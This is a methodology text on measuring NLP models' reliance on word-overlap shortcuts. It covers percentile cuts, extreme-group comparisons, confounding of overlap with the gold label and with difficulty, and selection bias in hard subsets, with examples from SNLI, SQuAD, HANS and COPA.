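Overlap scores often tie, which can make a percentile cut ambiguous. The coverage of a six-word hypothesis, for example, can take only seven values. If 150 of 1,000 examples have a coverage of exactly 1.0, a program selecting the top 10% keeps the 100 that come first in the file. If the file groups examples by topic or label, the subset will overrepresent some topics or labels. It is better to keep all 150 and report the true size of the subset.

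Some scores produce so many ties that percentile cutoffs are meaningless. In all five SQuAD questions quoted from Shinoda and colleagues, the question and the answer share no words. If 70% of a dataset scores zero like this, the bottom 20% is an arbitrary sample of the examples tied at zero, and the only meaningful split is between examples that score zero and those that score higher.

Skewed scores can also cause one end to mix very different examples. If most examples have a coverage between 0.6 and 0.8 and a long tail runs down to 0.1, the bottom fifth might range from 0.1 to 0.6 while the top fifth covers only 0.8 to 1.0. Reporting the mean score and range of each end makes this visible.

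Short texts are also overrepresented at both ends of a coverage ranking, even though coverage divides by length. Suppose each word of a hypothesis has a 70% chance of appearing in the premise, independently of the others. A four-word hypothesis then has full coverage 24% of the time, and a twelve-word one only 1.4% of the time. The four-word hypothesis has no matches 0.8% of the time, and the twelve-word one almost never. Comparing the average length at each end with the average in the middle can reveal this imbalance.

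### Keeping only the two ends

Psychologists have long debated the extreme groups approach, which compares only the highest and lowest scorers. One critic quoted in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) called it "a favorite dodge of lazy researchers", but it is still common. The paper gives an example from 1900, when Alfred Binet gave a battery of mental tests to the five children judged most intelligent and the six judged least intelligent in a class of 32, and compared the two groups' results.

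Using only the extremes increases the contrast in overlap but leaves fewer examples. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 examples whose overlap scores follow a normal curve, and the model's accuracy averages about 80% and rises by 3 percentage points for each standard deviation of overlap. If each end holds a share p of the examples, its average score is h/p standard deviations from the middle, where h is the height of the normal curve at the cut. The expected accuracy gap between the two ends is therefore 3 × 2h/p points. The standard error of this gap is the typical size of its chance error.

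| Share in each end | Examples used | Expected gap | Standard error | Gap / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 4.8 points | 2.5 points | 1.9 |
| 33% | 667 | 6.5 points | 3.1 points | 2.1 |
| 25% | 500 | 7.6 points | 3.6 points | 2.1 |
| 20% | 400 | 8.4 points | 4.0 points | 2.1 |
| 10% | 200 | 10.5 points | 5.7 points | 1.9 |

The model and the data are the same in every row, but the gap ranges from 4.8 to 10.5 points. Readers can't interpret a gap without knowing the cut, and a gap measured on 10% slices isn't directly comparable to one from another paper that used 20% slices.

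The last column shows how easy the gap is to tell apart from chance. Its values are highest when each end holds between a fifth and a third of the examples. Taking only the outermost tenths is no better than splitting the data in half. This agrees with what Preacher and colleagues call the twenty-seven per cent rule. A comparison of two group averages is most likely to detect a weak relation between two normally distributed measures when each group holds about 27% of the cases. Overlap scores are rarely normally distributed, but *Using the extreme groups strategy when measures are not normally distributed* describes simulations in which the best share was about the same for every shape of distribution except a flat one.

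Even the best two-end comparison uses less information than a straight line fitted to all 1,000 examples, which would give a ratio of 2.4 in the last column. Gelman and Park, in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, estimate that comparing the outer quarters or thirds is 80% to 90% as efficient as fitting a line, for normal or uniform distributions. That loss is small enough to accept for a result that is easy to understand.

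In psychology, the main argument for using extreme groups is that it saves money. By the formula in Preacher and colleagues, testing 100 people from the outer quarters of a normal distribution detects a weak linear trend about as well as testing 186 people drawn at random. But the saving depends on choosing people before testing them. In the usual overlap comparison, the model has already answered every question, so leaving out the middle saves nothing. Preacher (2015), in *Extreme Groups Designs*, calls this practice post hoc subgrouping and notes that it has the disadvantages of extreme groups without the advantages.

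Using only the outer quarters saves money when answers are expensive, such as when an experimenter wants human answers for comparison or is testing a slow and costly AI agent. Overlap scores cost almost nothing, so the experimenter can score the whole benchmark first and then pay only for answers to the examples in those quarters.

Extreme groups also inflate standardised effects, such as correlations, which express a relation relative to the spread of the data. In the benchmark above, the correlation between overlap and a right answer is 0.075 over all the examples, but 0.10 over the outer quarters alone and 0.13 over the outer tenths. It rises because leaving out the middle spreads the overlap scores further apart without making the answers more predictable at any given level of overlap. In simulations by Preacher and colleagues, the inflation was large for moderate correlations and nearly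 vanished for those close to 0 or 1. The slope of the line, here 3 points per standard deviation, does not have this bias. Experimenters should therefore calculate correlations from all the examples, and should not pool correlations from extreme groups with ordinary ones.

An analyst can use all the data and still report a simple difference by fitting a line to the full range, then multiplying its slope by the difference between the average scores of the high and low groups. The psychologist Gary McClelland proposes this method in a message that Gelman (2015) quotes in *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variable is a bad idea*. For the outer quarters of the example benchmark, the result is again 7.6 points, with a smaller chance error. The method is only right if the relation is a straight line.

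### What the middle can show

Here are three invented models with the same 10-point gap between the lowest and highest fifths of the overlap scores.

| | Lowest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 80% | 82.5% | 85% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Model D | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Model E | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Model D's accuracy jumps only where nearly all the words match. A rule like "every hypothesis word is in the premise, so it is entailment" would produce this jump if most of the fully covered pairs really were entailments. Model E does worse only on the examples with the least overlap, which might be badly written or need outside knowledge. Model C's steady rise has many possible explanations. The shape of each curve isn't enough to identify the cause, but it suggests what to check next, and accuracy at the two ends alone doesn't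 show that shape.

Comparing only the two ends can also miss a curved relation between overlap and accuracy. If accuracy is 80% at both ends and 90% in the middle, the gap is zero even though accuracy changes with overlap. Preacher and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use extreme groups where a curved relation is a serious possibility. A curve is usually a serious possibility for overlap, since many suspected shortcuts apply only above some level of matching.

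Cutting the data in half also hides a curved relationship. *The problem with cutting up continuous variables* (2015) shows this with data on people of different ages, where a split at the median age makes the pattern unrecognisable but ten-year slices show the curve clearly. According to the article, the number of slices and their edges are still arbitrary, and fitting a curve is better.

An overlap comparison should include both a plot of accuracy across all the bins and the accuracy gap between the highest-overlap and lowest-overlap examples. Ten equal-sized bins work for a test set of 1,000 or more examples, as long as examples with the same overlap score stay in the same bin. With 100 examples in a bin and accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the plot needs error bars, and small differences between bins could easily be noise. If the shortcut is a definite rule,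 it helps to plot the rule's success rate in each bin too.

### Two yes-or-no rules on twelve reading datasets

Sugawara and colleagues used yes-or-no cuts on a larger scale than anyone before them, applying them to twelve reading datasets. They ran two neural networks from 2017, BiDAF on the seven datasets that ask for a span of text or a free-form answer and the Gated-Attention Reader on the five multiple-choice ones.

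One of their rules is based on whether the model can answer from the first words of the question. For the SQuAD question "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?", BiDAF answered correctly given only the word "When", and the passage contains a single date, November 2014. Such cases were a minority on SQuAD, where exact match fell from 67.9% with full questions to 30.7% with the first four tokens, 14.0% with two and 7.0% with one. On QAngaroo, exact match fell only from 43.8% to 42.0% with one token. QAngaroo's questions are database entries such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England", so the first token already gives the type of answer.

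The other rule splits the questions by word overlap. After reducing words to their stems and dropping stop words, the researchers counted how often the question's words appear in each sentence of the passage. They then checked whether the sentence with the highest count contains the answer. On SQuAD, it did for 76.3% of the questions, although the passages average about five sentences.

The table gives the baseline's scores on the easy and hard subsets from this cut. The last column is for a combined hard subset of questions where the model scored zero given the first two tokens and the answer is not in the most similar sentence. Scores are exact match for the first five datasets, ROUGE-L (a measure of shared word sequences) for the next two, and accuracy for the rest.

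| Dataset | Answer in most similar sentence | Answer elsewhere | Gap | Combined hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 71.4 | 56.6 | 14.8 | 38.7 |
| AddSent | 50.2 | 28.1 | 22.1 | 18.2 |
| NewsQA | 42.9 | 37.8 | 5.1 | 27.9 |
| TriviaQA | 58.0 | 40.4 | 17.6 | 30.0 |
| QAngaroo | 41.7 | 43.9 | −2.2 | 2.3 |
| MS MARCO | 38.96 | 35.84 | 3.1 | 15.42 |
| NarrativeQA | 45.17 | 41.99 | 3.2 | 39.61 |
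| MCTest | 33.1 | 34.9 | −1.8 | 4.3 |
| RACE | 40.8 | 43.3 | −2.5 | 23.5 |
| MCScript | 74.0 | 75.8 | −1.8 | 28.7 |
| ARC Easy | 47.5 | 40.4 | 7.1 | 20.6 |
| ARC Challenge | 31.6 | 29.4 | 2.2 | 15.6 |

The largest gap is on AddSent, a version of SQuAD with added sentences that resemble the question but don't answer it. When the researchers deleted everything except the sentence most similar to the question, BiDAF's exact match rose from 50.2% to 71.4% on the questions whose answer was in that sentence. The other sentences had been leading BiDAF to wrong answers. On SQuAD, the same deletion added only 1.9 points.

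On MCTest, RACE and MCScript, the baseline did slightly worse when the answer was in the most similar sentence. This could mean that it did not match words on these datasets, but the split is also less exact there. A multiple-choice answer does not have to appear in the passage, so the researchers substituted the span that most resembled the correct option. When that span is the wrong one, the question is put in the wrong subset, which shrinks any accuracy gap between the subsets.

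To find out what made questions hard, the researchers read 30 questions from the easy subset and 30 from the combined hard subset of each dataset, 720 in total. They did not know which subset a question came from, and for each valid question they noted the minimum skill it required. On SQuAD, word matching was enough for 13 of 22 valid easy questions and 5 of 23 valid hard ones. Background knowledge was necessary for 5 of the easy questions and 11 of the hard ones. In ten of the twelve datasets, word matching was more often enough for easy questions, and knowledge was more often necessary for hard ones.

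So the cut separates questions that word matching can solve from those it can't. But it also separates questions by how much knowledge they need, so a lower score on the hard subset doesn't prove that a model relies on a shortcut. The hard subsets also contained more faulty questions. On ARC Easy, 30% of the sampled hard questions had no answer in the supplied text, compared with 3.3% of the easy ones.

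### When a model's mistakes define the hard subset

The baseline answered 4.3% of the questions in the combined hard subset of MCTest correctly. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. The baseline also scored below the guessing rate on the hard subsets of the other four multiple-choice datasets.

This happens because the hard subset contains only questions the baseline got wrong with only two tokens of the question. On MCTest, the baseline scored 33.9% with two tokens and 34.3% with the full question, so the rest of the question probably changed few of its answers. A wrong answer can become right only if it changes. Suppose the full question changes 10% of the baseline's answers on the hard subset, and 40% of the changed answers are right. Accuracy on the subset is then 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%, regardless of how hard the questions are.

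This method selects hard questions by the baseline's errors and puts every question the baseline had already got right in the easy subset. The combined hard subset holds 62.4% of MCTest, so for overall accuracy to be 34.3%, the baseline must have answered about 84% of the easy questions correctly. The gap between the two subsets is therefore 80 points. Cutting the same dataset by overlap alone gives a gap of −1.8 points with the same baseline. An overlap score depends only on the texts, so it can't select a model's errors directly.

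A model can score below the guessing rate even when nobody chose the examples based on model errors. Models scored below 10% on HANS because McCoy and colleagues had built the sentences so that a rule gave wrong answers, without looking at any model's errors. Checking whether a model's answers helped to choose the examples distinguishes the two cases.

Sugawara and colleagues took the low scores on their hard subsets as a sign that people may overestimate reading comprehension systems. The overlap cut supports this for SQuAD, where exact match is 14.8 points lower when the answer is outside the most similar sentence. The further drop from 56.6% to 38.7% in the combined subset is weaker evidence, since some of it must come from selection. Sugawara and colleagues did not propose the hard subsets as new benchmarks, and warned that removing the easy questions could introduce new biases.

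The problem is milder when the model that defines the subsets differs from the model under test. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) examines COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning. Given a premise such as "The man broke his toe", a model picks the more likely cause from two alternatives, such as "He got a hole in his sock" and "He dropped a hammer on his foot". The researchers trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the alternatives without the premise. It reached 59.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They called a test question easy if this model got it right in all three of its training runs, which gave 190 easy questions and 310 hard ones.

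With the premise restored, BERT scored 83.9% on the easy questions and 71.9% on the hard ones, and RoBERTa scored 91.6% and 85.3%. Both models score far above chance on the hard subset, so most of their answers do not just repeat the blind model's. An older method based on how often words occur together in a large collection of text scored 75.3% and 69.0%. Its gap of 6.3 points equals RoBERTa's, even though it was not trained on COPA and so could not have learned the dataset's telltale words. Some of the easy questions may therefore be easier for reasons other than those words.

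Retraining gives better evidence. The researchers wrote a second premise for each training example that made the wrong alternative the right one, so the telltale words no longer indicated the answer. After training on the original and new examples together, BERT scored 74.7% on the easy questions and 74.4% on the hard ones, and RoBERTa scored 88.9% and 89.0%. The test questions had not changed, so a fixed difference in difficulty can't explain why the gaps disappeared. But the combined training set was twice as large. When it was limited to the original size, gaps of 4.0 points for BERT and 2.0 for RoBERTa remained.

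In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven LLM judges, language models that decide which of two answers is better. Most of the judges scored above 90% on most measures. To separate their scores more, the researchers made a hard subset of 245 items that at least one judge had got wrong. They acknowledged that this was circular, and compared the subset with a separate set of 139 difficult items that Gemini 2.5 Pro helped build without reference to the judges' errors.

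On the subset built from errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 beat the generally stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 11.3 points at noticing when an answer left out something important. On the independent subset, Sonnet led by 3.4 points. Both comparisons had overlapping confidence intervals, so chance may explain the reversal just as well as selection does. The expected effect of selection is clearer for the weakest judge, GPT-4o-mini, which supplied many of the errors that defined the first subset. It detected only 12.5% of the factual errors there, compared with 26.9% on the independent subset. The two subsets contain different items, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

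Defining the easy subset by a model's successes also has a weakness, because a model can succeed on partial input without using a shortcut. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) gave three strong language models only the answer options of multiple-choice questions. In one example, a model could use a shortcut and choose "soda" because it is the only drink listed. But it could also notice that the other options, such as motor oil and Styrofoam plates, don't degrade, and infer that the question is about recycling.

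The researchers therefore asked the models to guess the missing question as well, and flagged an item as having a shortcut only if the answer was right and the guessed question was wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this reduced the share of flagged items from 83% to 6%. Ten models then answered the full questions. They averaged 60% on the flagged items, which were supposed to be easier, and 78% on the rest.

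## Separating overlap from the correct label

In NLI and paraphrase data, sorting examples by overlap also partly sorts them by correct label. Most high-overlap pairs are entailments or paraphrases, and most low-overlap pairs are neither. A model that answers "yes" when the words match and "no" when they don't will therefore be right most of the time on both groups, so its accuracy gap can be close to zero even if it ignores meaning entirely.

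### Why overlap and label go together

*Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018) ranked the pairs in SNLI by the number of shared words divided by the total number of words. Of the 1,000 top-ranked pairs, 50.8% were entailments, 40.7% neutral and 8.5% contradictions, compared with a third each in the whole dataset.

The mix of labels depends on the overlap score. About 96% of the SNLI pairs with full word coverage are entailments, nearly twice the share in that ranking. A hypothesis that adds one new word to a long premise can still rank near the top, but it no longer has full coverage, and hypotheses are often neutral because they add a new detail.

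The link is not just a habit of the crowd workers who write hypotheses. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, compared written hypotheses with pairs that a program had assembled from existing sentences, either by matching similar sentences or by translating foreign ones. Annotators labelled the assembled pairs afterwards. These are the average Jaccard scores in the training sets:

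| Source of the pairs | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI sample, written | 25.2% | 17.3% | 15.4% |
| News, written | 23.5% | 18.4% | 18.1% |
| News, matched | 46.6% | 21.8% | 23.0% |
| Wikipedia, written | 31.2% | 23.4% | 22.7% |
| Wikipedia, matched | 52.7% | 31.7% | 29.7% |
| Wikipedia, translated | 41.3% | 20.0% | 24.6% |

Overlap predicts the label much better in the assembled pairs, where nobody wrote the sentences to fit a label. Sentences that mean the same thing tend to share words, so overlap is evidence of entailment as well as a shortcut.

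The link between overlap and the correct label is also hard to remove on purpose. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, used GPT-5.2 to write an NLI benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures. They told the model not to write entailed hypotheses that overlapped heavily with their premises, and they filtered out pairs that two simpler models could label. Entailments still had the highest average overlap, at 0.41, compared with 0.34 for contradictions and 0.30 for neutral pairs. A rule based only on overlap (highest means entailment, middle contradiction, lowest neutral) had an F1 of 57.0% before filtering. After filtering, its F1 was 54.1% on the benchmark's normal set and 39.7% on its hard set.

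Paraphrase data has the same pattern. According to *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders* (2022), non-paraphrases have lower overlap than paraphrases in two standard collections, one of news sentences and one of tweets. In PAWS, whose designers chose pairs with high overlap under both labels, the two groups have about equal overlap. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports that BERT, trained on Quora questions, had an accuracy of 91.3% on Quora and 32.2% on the part of PAWS built from Quora. Zhang and colleagues report that 31.3% of the pairs in that part are paraphrases, so BERT did about as well as a program that labels every pair a paraphrase.

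### Accuracy by overlap and label in SNLI

Rajaee and colleagues made the most complete measurement of how overlap and label interact. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on SNLI. Since neither model had trained on SNLI, the researchers could combine its training, development and test sets into one large test set. They sorted the pairs into seven bins by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise, and merged the neutral and contradiction labels into non-entailment. The accuracies below are averages over three training runs.

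| Overlap | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 0.8 to below 1 | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Above 0 to 0.2 | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
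| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

At full overlap, both models label nearly every example an entailment. BERT gets 13.3% of the non-entailments right, compared with 67% for picking one of the three original labels at random. This bias almost disappears when even one hypothesis word is missing from the premise. In the next bin, BERT's accuracy on non-entailments is 83.0%.

At low overlap, the models are biased toward non-entailment, which Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse bias. In the lowest overlap bin above zero, BERT misclassifies 44.5% of the entailments but only 3.3% of the non-entailments. The reverse bias is weaker than the bias at full overlap but much more widespread. BERT favours non-entailment by more than 17 points in all four bins below 0.6.

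They also tested three methods for reducing such biases. The first trains the model for 20 epochs (passes through the data) instead of three. The second gives the model extra training on about 66,000 examples that a simple bag-of-words model either never classified correctly during training or classified correctly and later misclassified. The third, product of experts, multiplies the model's probabilities during training by those of a small, weak model, so examples that the weak model already gets right from surface features influence the main model less.

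On SNLI, these methods raised accuracy on non-entailments with high overlap, especially full overlap. At low overlap, they did no better than ordinary training, and on entailments they sometimes did worse. Testing only full overlap would have missed this. Even at full overlap, part of the improvement comes from predicting non-entailment more often. On the HANS challenge set, product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailments from 29.3% to 62.2% but lowered it on entailments from 98.5% to 71.6%, so the overall score rose by only 3 points.

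The bias seems to come from the task's training data. Without any NLI training, BERT correctly classified 57.5% of the entailments and 53.1% of the non-entailments in HANS when tested with a fill-in-the-blank prompt. After training in the 512-example setting, it got 100% and 0.1%. Training on examples balanced so that each label had the same spread of overlap gave 86.8% and 15.8%, though these figures varied a lot from run to run.

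### How a strong bias produces a small gap

Let e be the share of entailments in a bin. Accuracy over the whole bin is then

> pooled accuracy = e × accuracy on entailments + (1 − e) × accuracy on non-entailments

Suppose 90% of the full-overlap pairs are entailments, close to the 89% that McCoy and colleagues counted in MNLI, and 5% of the zero-overlap pairs are. BERT's pooled accuracies are

> full overlap: 0.90 × 99.7 + 0.10 × 13.3 = 91.1%
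>
> no overlap: 0.05 × 61.6 + 0.95 × 95.2 = 93.5%

BERT gets only about one in eight non-entailments right at full overlap, but its accuracy gap is −2.5 points (before rounding the two accuracies), which makes it look slightly better without shared words. Even a model that used only the shortcut would score 90% at full overlap and 95% without shared words, a gap of −5 points.

The share of entailments can also change the sign of the gap, even when the model's behaviour stays the same. If 96% of full-overlap examples are entailments, as in the SNLI figure above, BERT's pooled accuracy on them is 96.2% and the gap becomes +2.7 points.

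The label mix can also create a gap where overlap has no effect. A hypothetical model might get 95% of entailments and 80% of non-entailments right at every level of overlap. If entailments again make up 90% of high-overlap examples and 5% of low-overlap examples, the model would score 93.5% on the high-overlap examples and 80.8% on the low-overlap ones. Someone who looked only at this gap of nearly 13 points could easily mistake it for evidence of word matching.

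The same caution applies to ready-made hard sets. In SEA-NLI's normal set, every premise has one hypothesis for each label, but in the hard set, entailment is the most common label. Average performance was 11.6% lower on the hard set in the regional languages and 13.2% lower in English. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute the models' failures mainly to missing cultural knowledge, but the different label mix could have made the drop larger or smaller.

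### Repairing the comparison

The repair takes four steps and needs only the saved predictions.

1. **Make a table of overlap by label.** Put the number of examples and the accuracy in each cell. Mark each cell as consistent if the shortcut gives the right answer there and inconsistent if it gives the wrong one.
2. **Take the gap within each label.** Subtract accuracy at the low-overlap end from accuracy at the high-overlap end, separately for entailments and non-entailments.
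3. **Average the labels equally at each end.** This gives the accuracy each end would have if both labels were equally common.
4. **Subtract inconsistent from consistent.** Average the accuracies of the two consistent cells, then subtract the average for the two inconsistent cells.

Here is the result for BERT:

| | Full overlap | No overlap | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 99.7% (consistent) | 61.6% (inconsistent) | +38.1 points |
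| Non-entailment | 13.3% (inconsistent) | 95.2% (consistent) | −81.9 points |
| Label-balanced average | 56.5% | 78.4% | −21.9 points |

The last column shows the opposite signs that this shortcut should produce. Shared words help BERT with entailments and hurt it with non-entailments, which makes the high-overlap subset the easy one for entailments and the hard one for non-entailments.

The label-balanced gap removes the effect of the label mix, but it is a poor measure of reliance because it averages the two within-label gaps, whose opposite signs still partly cancel. If the within-label gaps had been +60 and −60, the label-balanced gap would have been zero. The label-balanced gap is useful for checking whether a model does worse overall on high-overlap or low-overlap examples.

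Comparing accuracy on consistent and inconsistent examples avoids this problem. BERT averages 97.5% on the consistent cells and 37.5% on the inconsistent ones, a gap of 60 points. For RoBERTa, the gap is 49 points.

A general preference for one label also leaves this gap unchanged, because it raises accuracy in one consistent and one inconsistent cell. The gap stays the same if all examples at one end of the overlap range are harder, since each end contains one cell of each kind. The invented model with 95% and 80% accuracy has a consistent-minus-inconsistent gap of zero, as it should.

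The calculation averages the cells instead of pooling the examples, and this choice affects the result. If each end had 1,000 pairs with the shares assumed above, the inconsistent group would contain 100 full-overlap non-entailments and 50 zero-overlap entailments. Pooling would give BERT 97.4% accuracy on the consistent group and 29.4% on the inconsistent group, a gap of 68 points, because the cell with the worst accuracy would have twice the weight of the other inconsistent cell.

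The shortcut is right on every consistent example and wrong on every inconsistent one, so if BERT's other answers were equally accurate on both, it would be using the shortcut on 60% of these pairs. Calculated separately, the share is 86% at full overlap and 34% at zero overlap. The zero-overlap estimate may be too high, because an entailment with no shared words can also be harder to recognise.

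The 60-point figure applies only to the two extreme bins, and full coverage is rare in SNLI. The same calculation on the adjacent bins (0.8 to below 1, and above 0 to 0.2) gives about 26 points, so a report should include the whole table as well as the final number.

Merging neutral and contradiction suits a shortcut that only distinguishes "entailment" from "not entailment", but it hides confusion between the two. On MNLI, *Multi-Perspective Inferrer* (2019) measured errors separately for entailment and neutral, and found that both were most error-prone when overlap was below 0.4. Rajaee and colleagues found very few errors on non-entailments in that range. The datasets and models differ, but one likely reason for the different results is that a neutral pair labelled as a contradiction counts as an error only when the labels are separate.

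The other two labels, entailment and contradiction, fit the reverse bias better. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) grouped the pairs in each SNLI class by their number of shared tokens and measured how much the text helped BERT predict the right label. The text helped least for entailments with no overlap and most for contradictions with no overlap. Running the comparison once with all three labels and once with only these two would show both effects.

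### When a cell is nearly empty

Weighting the cells equally gives a cell with five examples as much influence as one with five thousand. One changed answer among those five moves that cell's accuracy by 20 points and the consistent-minus-inconsistent gap by 10 points.

Inconsistent cells are often this small. About 3% of SNLI pairs have full coverage, and about 4% of those are not entailments, so a test set of 10,000 pairs would contain about a dozen such pairs. In the Quora data, about 200 of 400,000 pairs use the same words but differ in meaning, so a random test set of 10,000 would contain about five.

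The few examples may also be unusual. McCoy and colleagues counted 261 MNLI training pairs that contradict the overlap rule, and in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with another shortcut, by answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis drops a negation. High accuracy in this cell would then be weak evidence that the model resists word matching.

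Labelling errors also affect accuracy more in small cells. Suppose 96 of every 100 full-overlap pairs are truly entailments and annotators mislabel 1% of those as non-entailments. The non-entailment cell then contains about one wrongly labelled pair and four real non-entailments, so a perfect model would score only about 80% there. Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI contains noisy examples, especially in its minority groups. Reading every example in a small cell takes a few minutes and can catch these errors.

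The best remedy is more data of the same kind. An experimenter can test a model on a dataset's training set if the model didn't train on it, as Rajaee and colleagues did. This is hard to confirm for current large language models, since their training data may include public benchmarks.

Widening the bin also adds examples, but it can change the result. If the full-overlap cell has 10 non-entailments and the next bin has 190, merging them would raise BERT's accuracy from 13.3% to about 80% and almost hide the bias. Widening is safer when accuracy changes little between neighbouring bins.

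If neither remedy works, the experimenter can report the gap only within a label that has enough high-overlap and low-overlap examples. For example, a gap of 38.1 points among entailments supports the claim that BERT recognises entailments better when the words match. Testing whether BERT also mistakes non-entailments for entailments when the words match requires non-entailments with high overlap. If a benchmark has almost none, someone has to write them, as McCoy and colleagues did for HANS.

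### Multiple choice

A similar problem arises with multiple-choice questions, although they have no yes-or-no label. The suspected shortcut is to pick the option that shares the most words with the passage, so whether the correct option has more overlap than the wrong ones matters far more than the overlap of the question as a whole.

*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) uses this split on RACE and ReClor, two reading benchmarks with four options per question. Each option's score is the fraction of its words that it shares with the passage and question. A question is consistent if the right option has the highest score, and inconsistent otherwise.

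Suppose the four options score 0.50, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.40, and the first is right. The shortcut picks the second, so the question is inconsistent. To get a scale instead of two groups, we can subtract the highest score among the wrong options from the score of the right one, which gives −0.25 here. Sorting by this margin puts the questions that the shortcut answers correctly at one end and those it gets wrong at the other. Questions with a margin of zero are best kept apart, because the right option ties with a wrong one and the shortcut doesn't select a single answer.

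Shinoda and colleagues compared the overlap shortcut with one based on a single word that often appears in right or wrong options. In RACE, the word was "and". They trained BERT and RoBERTa only on questions where both shortcuts lead to the correct answer, then tested them on questions where only one does. The models did better on the overlap questions early in training, but on the single-word questions by the end. The researchers suggest these models may recognise overlap from the start, but need hundreds of training steps to learn a cue specific to one dataset.

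In another experiment, they trained BERT on 4,000 RACE questions and varied the share of inconsistent ones. When none of the training questions were inconsistent, accuracy was much higher on consistent test questions than on inconsistent ones. The two accuracies were equal only when 90% of the training questions were inconsistent.

If overlap had nothing to do with the answer, the correct option out of four would have the highest overlap 25% of the time, so 75% of the questions would be inconsistent. When 90% of the training questions are inconsistent, high overlap is a sign that an option is wrong. BERT therefore needed evidence against the shortcut to close the gap. This may be because it started with a preference for overlapping options, or because the consistent questions were easier for other reasons.

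A similar experiment on SQuAD varied the share of training examples whose answer was in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question. At almost every share, including very low ones, BERT did better on test examples of this kind than on others. Reliance learned from the training mix probably does not explain all of that gap.

### The same split for other biases

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the split into consistent and inconsistent examples to test the large language models LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B for two biases that do not involve overlap. Attestation bias is a tendency to answer "entailment" when the model would label the hypothesis true without a premise, regardless of which premise it is given. Relative frequency bias is a tendency to answer "entailment" when the premise's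 wording is rarer than the hypothesis's.

For example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube". A model would probably label the second sentence as true even without the first, so the pair is consistent with attestation bias. The reverse pair is inconsistent, because the model would also label "Google bought YouTube" as true, but owning a company doesn't imply having bought it.

The main test set contains 1,784 pairs, half of them entailments. McKenna and colleagues scored the models with the area under the precision-recall curve, rescaled so that random answers get 0% and perfect answers get 100%.

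| | Attestation, consistent | Attestation, inconsistent | Frequency, consistent | Frequency, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5% | 8.1% | 42.1% | 32.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0% | 10.8% | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1% | 31.5% | 63.3% | 53.0% |

The attestation gaps are very large, but each model's own judgments of what is true helped define its subsets. When the researchers used a majority vote of the three models instead, GPT-3.5's gap fell from 74.2 to 47.3 points, while the other two models' gaps grew slightly.

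They also removed the label confound by replacing the verb phrase of each premise with a random one, so that the premise almost never entailed the hypothesis and "not entailment" became the right answer throughout. GPT-3.5 still answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the hypotheses it labeled true and 18.8% of the others. The label mix can't explain this difference because both groups have the same label. However, a manual check found that 9.6% of the altered pairs were entailments by accident.

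The choice of metric also affects the measured gap, as a short test of GPT-4 shows. GPT-4 gave no probabilities, so McKenna and colleagues used F1 for the entailment label, which was 85.1% on examples consistent with attestation bias and 67.6% on inconsistent ones. But F1 rises with the share of entailments. If that share is p, a program that always answers "entailment" has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). This baseline was 70.3% on the consistent subset and 62.0% on the inconsistent one, which implies shares of about 54% and 45%. GPT-4 beat the baseline by 14.8 points on the consistent subset and 5.6 on the inconsistent one, so the gap between subsets is 9.2 points after subtracting the baseline, compared with 17.5 in raw F1.

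## Separating overlap from difficulty

Even when the labels are balanced, low-overlap examples tend to be harder for any reader, so a model that never relies on word matching can still do worse on them. In the equation for the accuracy gap, this effect is the term c_easy − c_hard, the difference in accuracy on answers that don't come from the shortcut. An experimenter needs some estimate of that term to infer shortcut reliance from the gap.

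### Why low-overlap examples are often harder

A question that repeats the passage's words usually leads the reader to one sentence, while a question in different words may require recognizing a synonym, making an inference or combining facts from several places. In *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (Hwang, Kim and Lee, 2025), three experts rated statements from English exams on how many passage sentences a reader needs to check each statement and how far its wording departs from the passage. Education researchers have linked both properties to difficulty.

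The sample passage is about Mia, who bakes. The statement "Mia's specialty was a chocolate cake" nearly copies a sentence of the passage. A reader must infer "Mia's cake was better than the other contestants' cakes" from a sentence about her winning first place. To check that her success encouraged her to consider becoming a professional baker, a reader must combine the sentence about first place with a later one about culinary school.

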